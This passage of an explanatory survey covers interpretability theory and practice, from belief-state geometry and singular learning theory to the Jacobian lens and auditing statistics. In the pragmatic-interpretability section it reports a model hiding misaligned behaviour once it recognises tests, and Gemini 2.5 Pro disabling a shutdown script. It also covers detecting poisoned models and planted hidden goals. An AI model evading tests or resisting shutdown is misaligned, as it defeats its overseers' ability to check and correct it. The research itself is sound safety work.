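Here z_s is the token at position s, T with the superscript z_s is the transition matrix given that token, and T without a superscript carries the hidden states forward without a new observation. In Mess3, each step forward multiplies a token's influence by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. When x is 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so about 5 per cent of the influence is left after five steps.

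The trained network's attention weights decayed at this rate. The vectors that the attention layer moved between positions pointed towards the three corners of the triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that the restricted equation also predicts, and the MLP then turned it into the belief geometry. For this small network, the theory accounts for both the final representation and the steps that lead to it.

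### Separate beliefs about separate things

A realistic source has far too many combinations of hidden states for each to have its own dimension in the residual stream. To study how transformers deal with this, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026, *Transformers learn factored representations*) ran five independent sources side by side, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged their outputs into one stream with 432 different tokens. Nothing in the tokens shows that there are five sources. A network that tracks every combination needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but one that keeps a separate belief about each source needs only 5 × 2 = 10.

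The prediction was 10 dimensions if the network kept its five beliefs separate and 135 if it combined them. After training, 11 dimensions explained 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. The main network's residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few for the combined form, but a network four times as wide also kept the beliefs separate.

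The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the sources look correlated to an observer, so keeping a separate belief about each source loses information. The networks still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though those trained with a lot of noise expanded later. Transformers seem to favour separate parts even when this makes them somewhat less accurate. That is encouraging for every method that explains a network part by part, although these networks had only four layers and each source was very simple.

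*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, November 2026) extended the result to agents that react to each other. The transformers in this study also kept the belief about each agent in a separate subspace. When the researchers overwrote the belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implies, so here the network uses the belief to make its predictions. The method did not work equally well for every process.

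They also proved that any joint process can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so dividing a process into agents does not show that it really consists of them. The division is informative only if it reduces the number of dimensions, and that reduction can disappear when an observer sees a coarser version of the agents' behaviour. This is a concern for text because it records only a small part of what its writers see and do.

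### Large models and ordinary text

Language models can also learn an artificial source from a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From position 15,000 onwards, linear probes could read the belief states, with the best layer reaching an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief at the last ten positions shifted the predictions towards those that the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not.

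Some of the high probe scores don't depend on the source's longer-range structure. For three of the four families of sources, activations also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses the last three to five letters. Its activations contained enough information for better predictions than it made, so part of the belief state was present but unused.

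If each update needed its own layer, a model with 32 layers could not update a belief over thousands of tokens. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a transformer that arranges the updates in a binary tree, so its depth grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. For example, 16 updates take four rounds instead of 16. This proves that a transformer could do the calculation, but trained models may do something else.

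Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in a model reading ordinary web text, whose hidden states nobody knows. Beliefs over three states should form a triangle in the activations. Levinson grouped 16,384 SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B by direction and found 13 groups that seemed to form a triangle or tetrahedron. If such a shape represents a mixture of beliefs, a position within it should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of the 13 groups passed this test in at least one region, and none of the three control groups did.

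This is weak evidence because there were only three controls. If passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real, all three would still fail about 29 per cent of the time. Experiments that pushed the model towards a corner of the shape were also inconclusive, because the controls' scores overlapped with most of the others. One group, which seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person, did well on prediction and had the highest steering score. Levinson regards the results as preliminary and concludes that confirming them would require data sets in which the hidden state is known.

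This dependence on a known source is the theory's main limit. In principle, any body of text has a hidden Markov model if the model can have infinitely many states, but nobody can write that model down or calculate its belief states. Games without hidden information are easier because the belief state is the current position, which researchers found in Othello-GPT.

The theory might even have suggested the labels that made Othello-GPT's board easy to read. Swapping all the colours on the board together with the player to move leaves the legal continuations unchanged, so a description that keeps only what matters for the future can use "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". But this reasoning is hindsight, and it requires knowing the rules of the game.

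### Measuring how tightly the data fix a solution

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the loss instead, so it can be applied without knowing the source of the data. In Bayesian statistics, every setting of the parameters receives a weight according to how well it explains n training examples. The free energy of a group of similar settings is the negative logarithm of their total weight, and for large n it is approximately

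$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where L is the lowest average loss in the group and λ is its learning coefficient. A group with a lower free energy is more probable.

The learning coefficient measures effective complexity. Among the settings near the best one, the share whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to

$$\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

as ε becomes small. With n examples, the data can hardly distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than 1/n. The share that still fits is therefore about 1/n to the power λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n. A direction in which the loss rises like a parabola contributes ½ to λ, one in which it rises like a fourth power contributes ¼, and one that makes no difference contributes nothing. If only the sum of two parameters matters, for example, λ is ½ instead of 1. A network with 124 million parameters, such as GPT-2 Small,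 could have a λ of at most 62 million, and any redundancy lowers it.

Suppose two solutions have learning coefficients that differ by 10. With a million examples, the penalty for the more complex solution, expressed per example, is

$$\frac{10\,\log(10^6)}{10^6} \approx 0.00014$$

The complex solution becomes more probable only if its loss is lower by more than this. With a billion examples, a difference of about 0.0000002 is enough. As data accumulate, the most probable solution can therefore change suddenly from a simple, less accurate one to a complex, more accurate one. If training behaves similarly, a network should learn in stages, with λ changing between them.

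To estimate λ for a trained network, researchers make small random changes to its parameters w*, favouring changes that keep the loss low, and record how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big)$$

where β controls how strongly the random draws favour a low loss. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues followed this estimate through the training of small transformers, including a two-layer, attention-only language model with 3 million parameters. Its rises and plateaus divided training into stages, which matched changes in what the model had learned, from common word pairs to induction heads.

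### Comparing the geometry with a known circuit

Researchers have since applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion, but at that scale they had no independently identified circuit to compare the results with. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) made such a comparison in Pythia-1B, using the task of closing nested brackets of several types. Using interventions alone, they assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. One group of these components tracks which brackets are open. Removing the directions that carry this information cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random directions made little difference.

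They then measured how the loss changes around each component's parameters at 154 points in training. If the theory and the circuit describe the same thing, the data should constrain the most important components most tightly. At the end of training, the estimates of λ and the ablation results for the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64, but for brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16.

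From one checkpoint to the next, the average curvature of the loss around a component tended to change along with the effect of ablating that component, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation is almost the same, 0.50, when a component's curvature is compared with the typical ablation effect across the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a trend that all components share, and researchers cannot use that trend to locate a particular circuit.

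Ji and colleagues also found that, under standard settings, the random draws used for the estimates changed each weight by several times its usual size, which altered the model's predictions. A pull towards the trained parameters strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the draws. When the team restricted the draws to changes that preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature explained nearly the whole estimate, and the correction for everything else was about 0.03 per cent. The estimate also kept growing as the draws favoured low loss more strongly, without settling on one value of λ. Statisticians measured curvature long before singular learning theory, so it is unclear how much the theory adds in this case.

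### Probing a network with small changes to its data

The same random draws can show which parts of a network respond to which patterns in text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed the method from physics, where the susceptibility of a material is its response to a small outside field. Their outside field is a slight change in the mix of training data, such as more computer code. For a component C and a token y after the text x, the susceptibility is

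$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

where φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only C's weights vary, ℓ_xy is the loss on that one token, and the covariance is over the random draws.

After the text "cup red sky cup", an induction head predicts "red". If the changes to the head that damage the model most also make "red" less likely, the susceptibility is negative after subtracting the head's average, and the head probably helps to predict "red". If those changes make "red" more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head seems to suppress the word. The researchers calculated these values for many tokens and all 16 heads of a transformer with 3 million parameters. Patterns in the values separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. A single pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per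 cent in the second, so all other differences between the heads lie in the remaining 5 and 1 per cent.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters. For instance, sentence-ending full stops and decimal points fall in different clusters. About half of the clusters matched features from SAEs trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M. Two methods that start so differently would be unlikely to agree this often by chance. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

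The team has a mathematical reason to expect clusters. The true probabilities of every next token after every context form a table that can be broken into basic patterns. Tokens that follow their contexts because of the same patterns should have similar susceptibilities. But nobody has this table for human text, so researchers cannot calculate the clusters in advance. They have to find the clusters in the network and then infer the patterns, which is the reverse of what Shai and colleagues did with the fractal.

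The theory also doesn't match how people train networks. Watanabe's results describe the whole range of parameter settings that the data make plausible, while gradient descent follows one path and ends at one setting. Sampling the whole range is not feasible, so Baker and colleagues sample only near the trained parameters. They assume that these parameters are at a local minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training a large model before it reaches one. Gradient descent may also never find some solutions with low free energy. The estimates can still be useful measurements of a network, but the theory does not prove that training is more likely to reach solutions with lower free energy.

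### When two learners must share a variable

A theory could also say something about a network's contents by proving that all good learners end up with certain variables in common. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two learners that make the same predictions about the same observations but may use different hidden variables to do so. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

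- For someone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂.
- An observer can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If X₁ and X₂ are two long series of tosses of the same coin, the coin's bias comes close to meeting both conditions. The tosses are independent once the bias is known, and either series is enough to estimate it well.

If one learner has a variable Λ that meets the first condition and the other has a variable Λ′ that meets the second, then Λ determines Λ′. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, yet each of them fixes the value of Λ′. Two independent quantities can both fix the same value only if that value is constant, so Λ′ cannot vary once Λ is known. If each learner's variable meets both conditions, each determines the other, so the two variables contain the same information even if they encode it differently.

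The argument survives small errors. In bits of information, the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ satisfies

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'\mid X_1) + H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)$$

and the three terms on the right measure how far the conditions fail. Suppose the variable is a single hidden bit, and each part of the observations contains one reading of it that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The right-hand side is then about 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing about a variable with only one bit. With five independent readings in each part, it falls to 0.09. Learners should therefore agree most reliably on variables that leave many traces in the data, such as the language of a document, and less reliably on something that a single word gives away.

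If networks behave like these learners, researchers could examine the data to decide which concepts to look for. But the theorem does not specify how a network encodes a shared variable, so they would still have to find it among the activations. They would also have to choose how to divide the observations, and many divisions have no natural latent.

Researchers have barely tested these conditions on large networks. There is some evidence that different networks learn similar things. For example, Yuan and Søgaard found similar features in seven language models trained on Othello. Barez and colleagues list such universality among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. But similar features could also result from similar architectures or training methods. A direct test would have to estimate all three error terms for a variable in real text, then check whether that variable can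 be translated between two models' activations. Such quantities are already hard to estimate for long texts.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want a theory of training as a whole, which they call learning mechanics because they treat training as motion. The parameters move through the space of possible settings, gradients act as forces, and the network settles near a minimum of the loss as a physical system settles near a minimum of its energy. Part of their evidence comes from simplified cases that theorists can solve exactly. One is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions. If it starts with small weights, it tends to learn the strongest patterns in its data first, so researchers can calculate the stages of its training instead of discovering them.

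Neural scaling laws, the edge of stability and the neural feature ansatz are examples of simple empirical laws. Scaling laws predict the loss of a larger model well but contain no information about its parts.

The edge of stability concerns the curvature of the loss. If the loss along some direction u is ½su², where s is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes u to

$$u_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta s)\,u$$

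The steps shrink towards the minimum only if the curvature s is below 2/η, where η is the step size. Above that limit, each step overshoots further than the last. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. Under full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, the largest curvature of a real network often rises to this limit and then stays near it without making training fail. The step size therefore influences which solution the network reaches, and analysing the data alone would not reveal this effect.

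The neural feature ansatz comes closest to the concerns of interpretability. For a layer with weight matrix W, it is the observation that

$$W^{\top}W \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[g\,g^{\top}\big]^{\alpha}$$

holds approximately in many trained networks. Here g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input, and α is a fixed power. In other words, a layer amplifies the directions in its input to which the output is most sensitive. As the word "ansatz" suggests, theorists started from this relation as an informed guess, and they do not yet have a general derivation of it.

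Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to support each other. Learning mechanics, as a theory of training, would identify the variables and organising principles that matter in large models, giving the study of individual mechanisms a firmer basis. The researchers accept assumptions about a network's weights as temporary tools but eventually want to derive them from the training procedure. By that standard, a theory would need to explain why and when gradient descent produces the sparsity and linear representations that many interpretability methods rely on.

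Even with a law like the ansatz, researchers still have much work to do to get a list of features. The ansatz could rank the directions to examine in each layer, starting with those that affect the output most. But like other standard factorisations, it gives no more directions than the layer's input has dimensions, which is too few to separate features in superposition.

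## Research that proceeds without a general theory

No theory yet lets researchers list every feature in a network, but companies still have to decide whether a finished model is safe to release. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post explaining the decision, recommends starting from a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest methods first and judging every method by its results.

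### Judging methods by results

The DeepMind team pairs each long-term goal with a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on today's models. If the goal is for future models to behave the same in tests as in ordinary use, the proxy task is to take a current model that behaves differently in tests and remove the difference.

The post's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers derived a direction from the model's activations on one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. They did this with little knowledge of how the model recognises a test, and sparse autoencoders did not supply a better direction. The true rate may differ from 8 per cent, because the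 subtraction only partly removed the recognition and could have caused some of the misbehaviour.

The team's work on SAEs also contributed to the decision. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error would allow researchers to do. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, published by János Kramár and colleagues in 2025, compared ordinary linear probes with classifiers that read only a few SAE features at detecting harmful requests. The team had expected the sparse classifiers to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of prompt, since each feature should have a recognisable meaning, but they mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge.

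A probe has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained on labelled examples of the exact question. An SAE has to contain a suitable feature already, and its classifier cannot use anything lost in the reconstruction error. SAEs did better when researchers did not know what to look for. Researchers used them to find, for example, features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a named person. The DeepMind team therefore still recommends SAEs for discovery, but prefers a purpose-built data set once there is a clear question.

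Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning and change its prompt, without looking inside the network. Researchers studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in a setting where the model solved maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. This is good evidence for their explanation because changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour as expected. However, the method depends on the written reasoning revealing what drives the behaviour.

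The post still treats complete reverse engineering as one bet among several, but argues that the obstacles, such as reconstruction errors and self-repair, show little sign of disappearing. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also moved away from full decomposition, towards current safety work and describing model cognition at several levels.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard selects methods that beat simple alternatives, whether or not they produce understanding. In the discussion below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another participant replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The DeepMind team accepts understanding as a goal if it leads to a prediction that could fail,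 such as which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. But this condition favours understanding that can be tested on current models, and a theory like Carnot's might take decades to meet it.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens shows how much researchers can learn without dividing a network into parts. Shone and Dunlap used it to read the vectors that neurons write, but Gurnee and colleagues designed it to read a whole activation vector as a ranked list of words. For each layer ℓ, they compute one matrix:

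$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how the final residual stream at position t′ changes when the stream at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly. In a single text, it mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with the context's effect on that word. Averaging over all later positions and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens leaves mainly the general tendency. As with the neurons' vectors, the unembedding matrix then turns the result into a score for every token.

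Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that assumes every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. The tuned lens learns a map for each layer that predicts the model's final output. It predicts this output better than the Jacobian lens does, so it often shows the answer when researchers want to see the steps leading to it.

Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant":

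$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The columns of V are the lens directions for the two words, and V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The vector c contains the activation's coordinates along these directions, and σ swaps the two coordinates. This swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a known hidden step, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

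Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer. If the "spider" direction just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The team also represented hidden concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over several prompts that imply the same concept. It then split each average into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the team held the concept's lens coordinates fixed.

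This is stronger evidence than most readouts have, but it applies only to the kind of reasoning tested. When the model is given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the lens both when the model names the language and when it continues the text. Swapping in "French" changes the model's answer when it is asked to name the language, and changes its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. A word can therefore appear in the lens even when the model is not using it for its current task.

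The lens can also fail to show information that the model uses. When the model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks them in about the right place, but no numbers appear in the lens. Numbers appear only when the model has to report the line's length or work something out from it. An auditor who read the lens only while the model was continuing the text would wrongly conclude that the model does not track length.

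Other failures come from the lens's design. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not show up at all. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. Readouts from the first third of the network are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot interpret some later ones either. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) traced some errors to positions with very noisy derivatives. Their new version finds hidden steps more reliably. It groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group and gives little weight to groups with poor readouts.

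Neel Nanda reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Nanda calls the evidence for a working memory inside models compelling. But he expects the lens to miss things and produce many false positives, so he thinks it will be most useful for suggesting hypotheses. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports less success with a much smaller and older model. Gurnee and colleagues had mainly studied large production models and did not know whether small ones have the same structure.

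The lens avoids the problem of where to start by working backwards from the vocabulary. The output scores are one of the few places in a language model where every coordinate has a known meaning, because each corresponds to one token. Because the method relies on these scores, it needs little compute and its results are easy to read, but it is weakest for concepts that have no word and in layers far from the output.

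### AI systems that read and write weights

A machine might be able to read parameters that people cannot. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read, repair and write the weights of other networks without gradient descent. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, summarises one repair, to a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. Astra received the network's weights and changed 3.5 per cent of the 171,664 in a single reply. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

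Another repair by Astra raised the mathematics score of a Qwen language model. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite an analysis which found that the edit mainly stopped the model from getting stuck in loops, and that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings for generating text. The higher score alone therefore doesn't show that Astra repaired the model's mathematical ability. Astra also had Python and could run the model, so it may have found the edit by search rather than understanding, a possibility that *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises about such edits in general.

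Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, spent three days testing the claims. They confirmed that Astra can write a network that plays the video game Breakout in one reply, without tools or training. Its networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with the 517 that the MIT team had reported. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it had not memorised a network.

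Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also succeeded by reading. Each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts on four trained networks, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. This control is similar to testing an SAE on a random transformer, and the method passed it.

The best result for interpretability came from translating a network back into code. Both models received the Breakout network that Astra had written and were not allowed to run it. Each separately wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Their explanations also agreed that the network ignores the bricks, two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

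This network was unusually easy to decode. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of its units act as simple switches because Astra had designed a strategy and translated it into weights. A network trained in the usual way on the same task has almost no zero weights. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra worked out where objects appear on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does. Much of the information it recovered is in the input layer, where a person can also see it with a simple heatmap.

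Writing a network is similarly limited when the task has no obvious program. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of every digit gives 82.0 per cent, and a trained network of the same shape gives 96.7 per cent.

Network size is another limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an experiment in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested leading AI agents on 42 tasks and found that they can read small networks but cannot yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

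In the test most relevant to safety, Astra had to find tampered language models from their weights alone, without running any code. It identified a small model poisoned during training in all 10 runs and one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10. It also identified malicious adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model, in 23 of 32 cases. But it never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour, so an auditor would know which model to reject without knowing what was wrong with it.

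Such successes amount to understanding only when the machine returns an explanation. The Breakout program is one, even though no person found it, because it is short, people can read it, and researchers can compare it with the network move by move. An edit that raises a score is only a repair, and the Qwen case shows how easily people can misdescribe one.

AI systems could therefore do much of the searching, as they already do when they write descriptions of neurons. But researchers would still need a test of correctness and a rule for choosing among the explanations that pass it. If a network with six hidden neurons has tens of thousands of acceptable labellings, a faster search will mostly produce more of them. Checks are even more necessary if an AI system explains another system whose honesty is in question, because people then have to rely on an explanation they could not find themselves.

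### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious programme shortly after DeepMind announced its change. Gao compares mechanistic understanding with a debugger, which shows a programmer what a program is doing. Without one, the programmer has to run many small experiments and may never notice a wrong assumption. Mechanistic understanding matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as when a scheming model and an honest one give identical answers. Gao also argues that future AI systems may differ greatly from today's, and that researchers who know why a method works can better judge whether it will keep working.

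One reply was that full understanding is not worth pursuing, whatever its benefits, if it is probably impossible. OpenAI had already offered some evidence that full understanding is possible in small models. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so researchers have less to trace.

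For each of several simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found uses five channels of the residual stream, two MLP neurons, and one query-key channel and one value channel in an attention layer. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. The attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

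Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same loss. Researchers in the ambitious programme can therefore measure progress by whether circuits become smaller at a fixed level of performance. This measure is better than reconstruction error because the parts have to do the task by themselves, although it still depends on which tasks researchers choose.

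A weight-sparse transformer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same capability, and the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making the weights sparser simplifies the circuits but reduces capability, though making the model larger improves this trade-off. The team also picked by hand the tasks that the circuits cover. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that even in a transformer of this kind, most individual weights lack a single short description.

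No company is likely to train its leading model at 100 times the usual cost, and the DeepMind team sees no sign that such methods will become cheap enough for frontier models. OpenAI's alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, learn maps between their activations, and use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one. Early results are encouraging, but the maps can introduce errors and need the same justification as the maps in causal abstraction.

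The two programmes also lead to different predictions. If the pragmatic researchers are right, methods chosen on today's proxy tasks should keep working on the next generation of models, and simple methods should usually work as well as complicated ones. If Gao is right, such methods should fail in ways their users cannot anticipate, while knowledge of mechanisms should carry over. Researchers can check whether the methods still work with every new model, but they can hardly check whether knowledge of mechanisms carries over until they have explained some model in much more detail.

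### When an audit finds nothing

Researchers can conclude much less when a practical method finds nothing than when it finds something. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people who cannot understand a model's internal mechanisms struggle to rule out harmful behaviour.

Suppose an auditor examines n randomly chosen conversations and finds no problem, using a method that detects a share s of real problems. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, problems could still occur in a share of conversations as high as

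$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

With 1,000 conversations and a method that detects 70 per cent of problems, the upper limit on the problem rate is about 0.43 per cent. A model with a million conversations a day could still cause more than 4,000 problems daily. Examining more conversations lowers the limit, but only for conversations like those in the sample.

The value of s is harder to establish. The DeepMind team recommends a proxy task in which researchers plant a hidden goal in a model and count how often auditors find it. The resulting detection rate may not apply to real hidden goals, which may have developed differently. If a method cannot detect a real goal at all, s is zero and the formula sets no limit. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen with the Jacobian lens, because a harmful habit that training has made automatic might never appear in the readout.

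Using several methods is sensible because another method may catch what the lens misses. But multiplying their miss rates assumes that they fail independently. Two methods that each miss 30 per cent of problems would together miss 9 per cent if their errors were unrelated, and 30 per cent if both missed the same ones. Methods that all look for linear directions may well miss the same problems.
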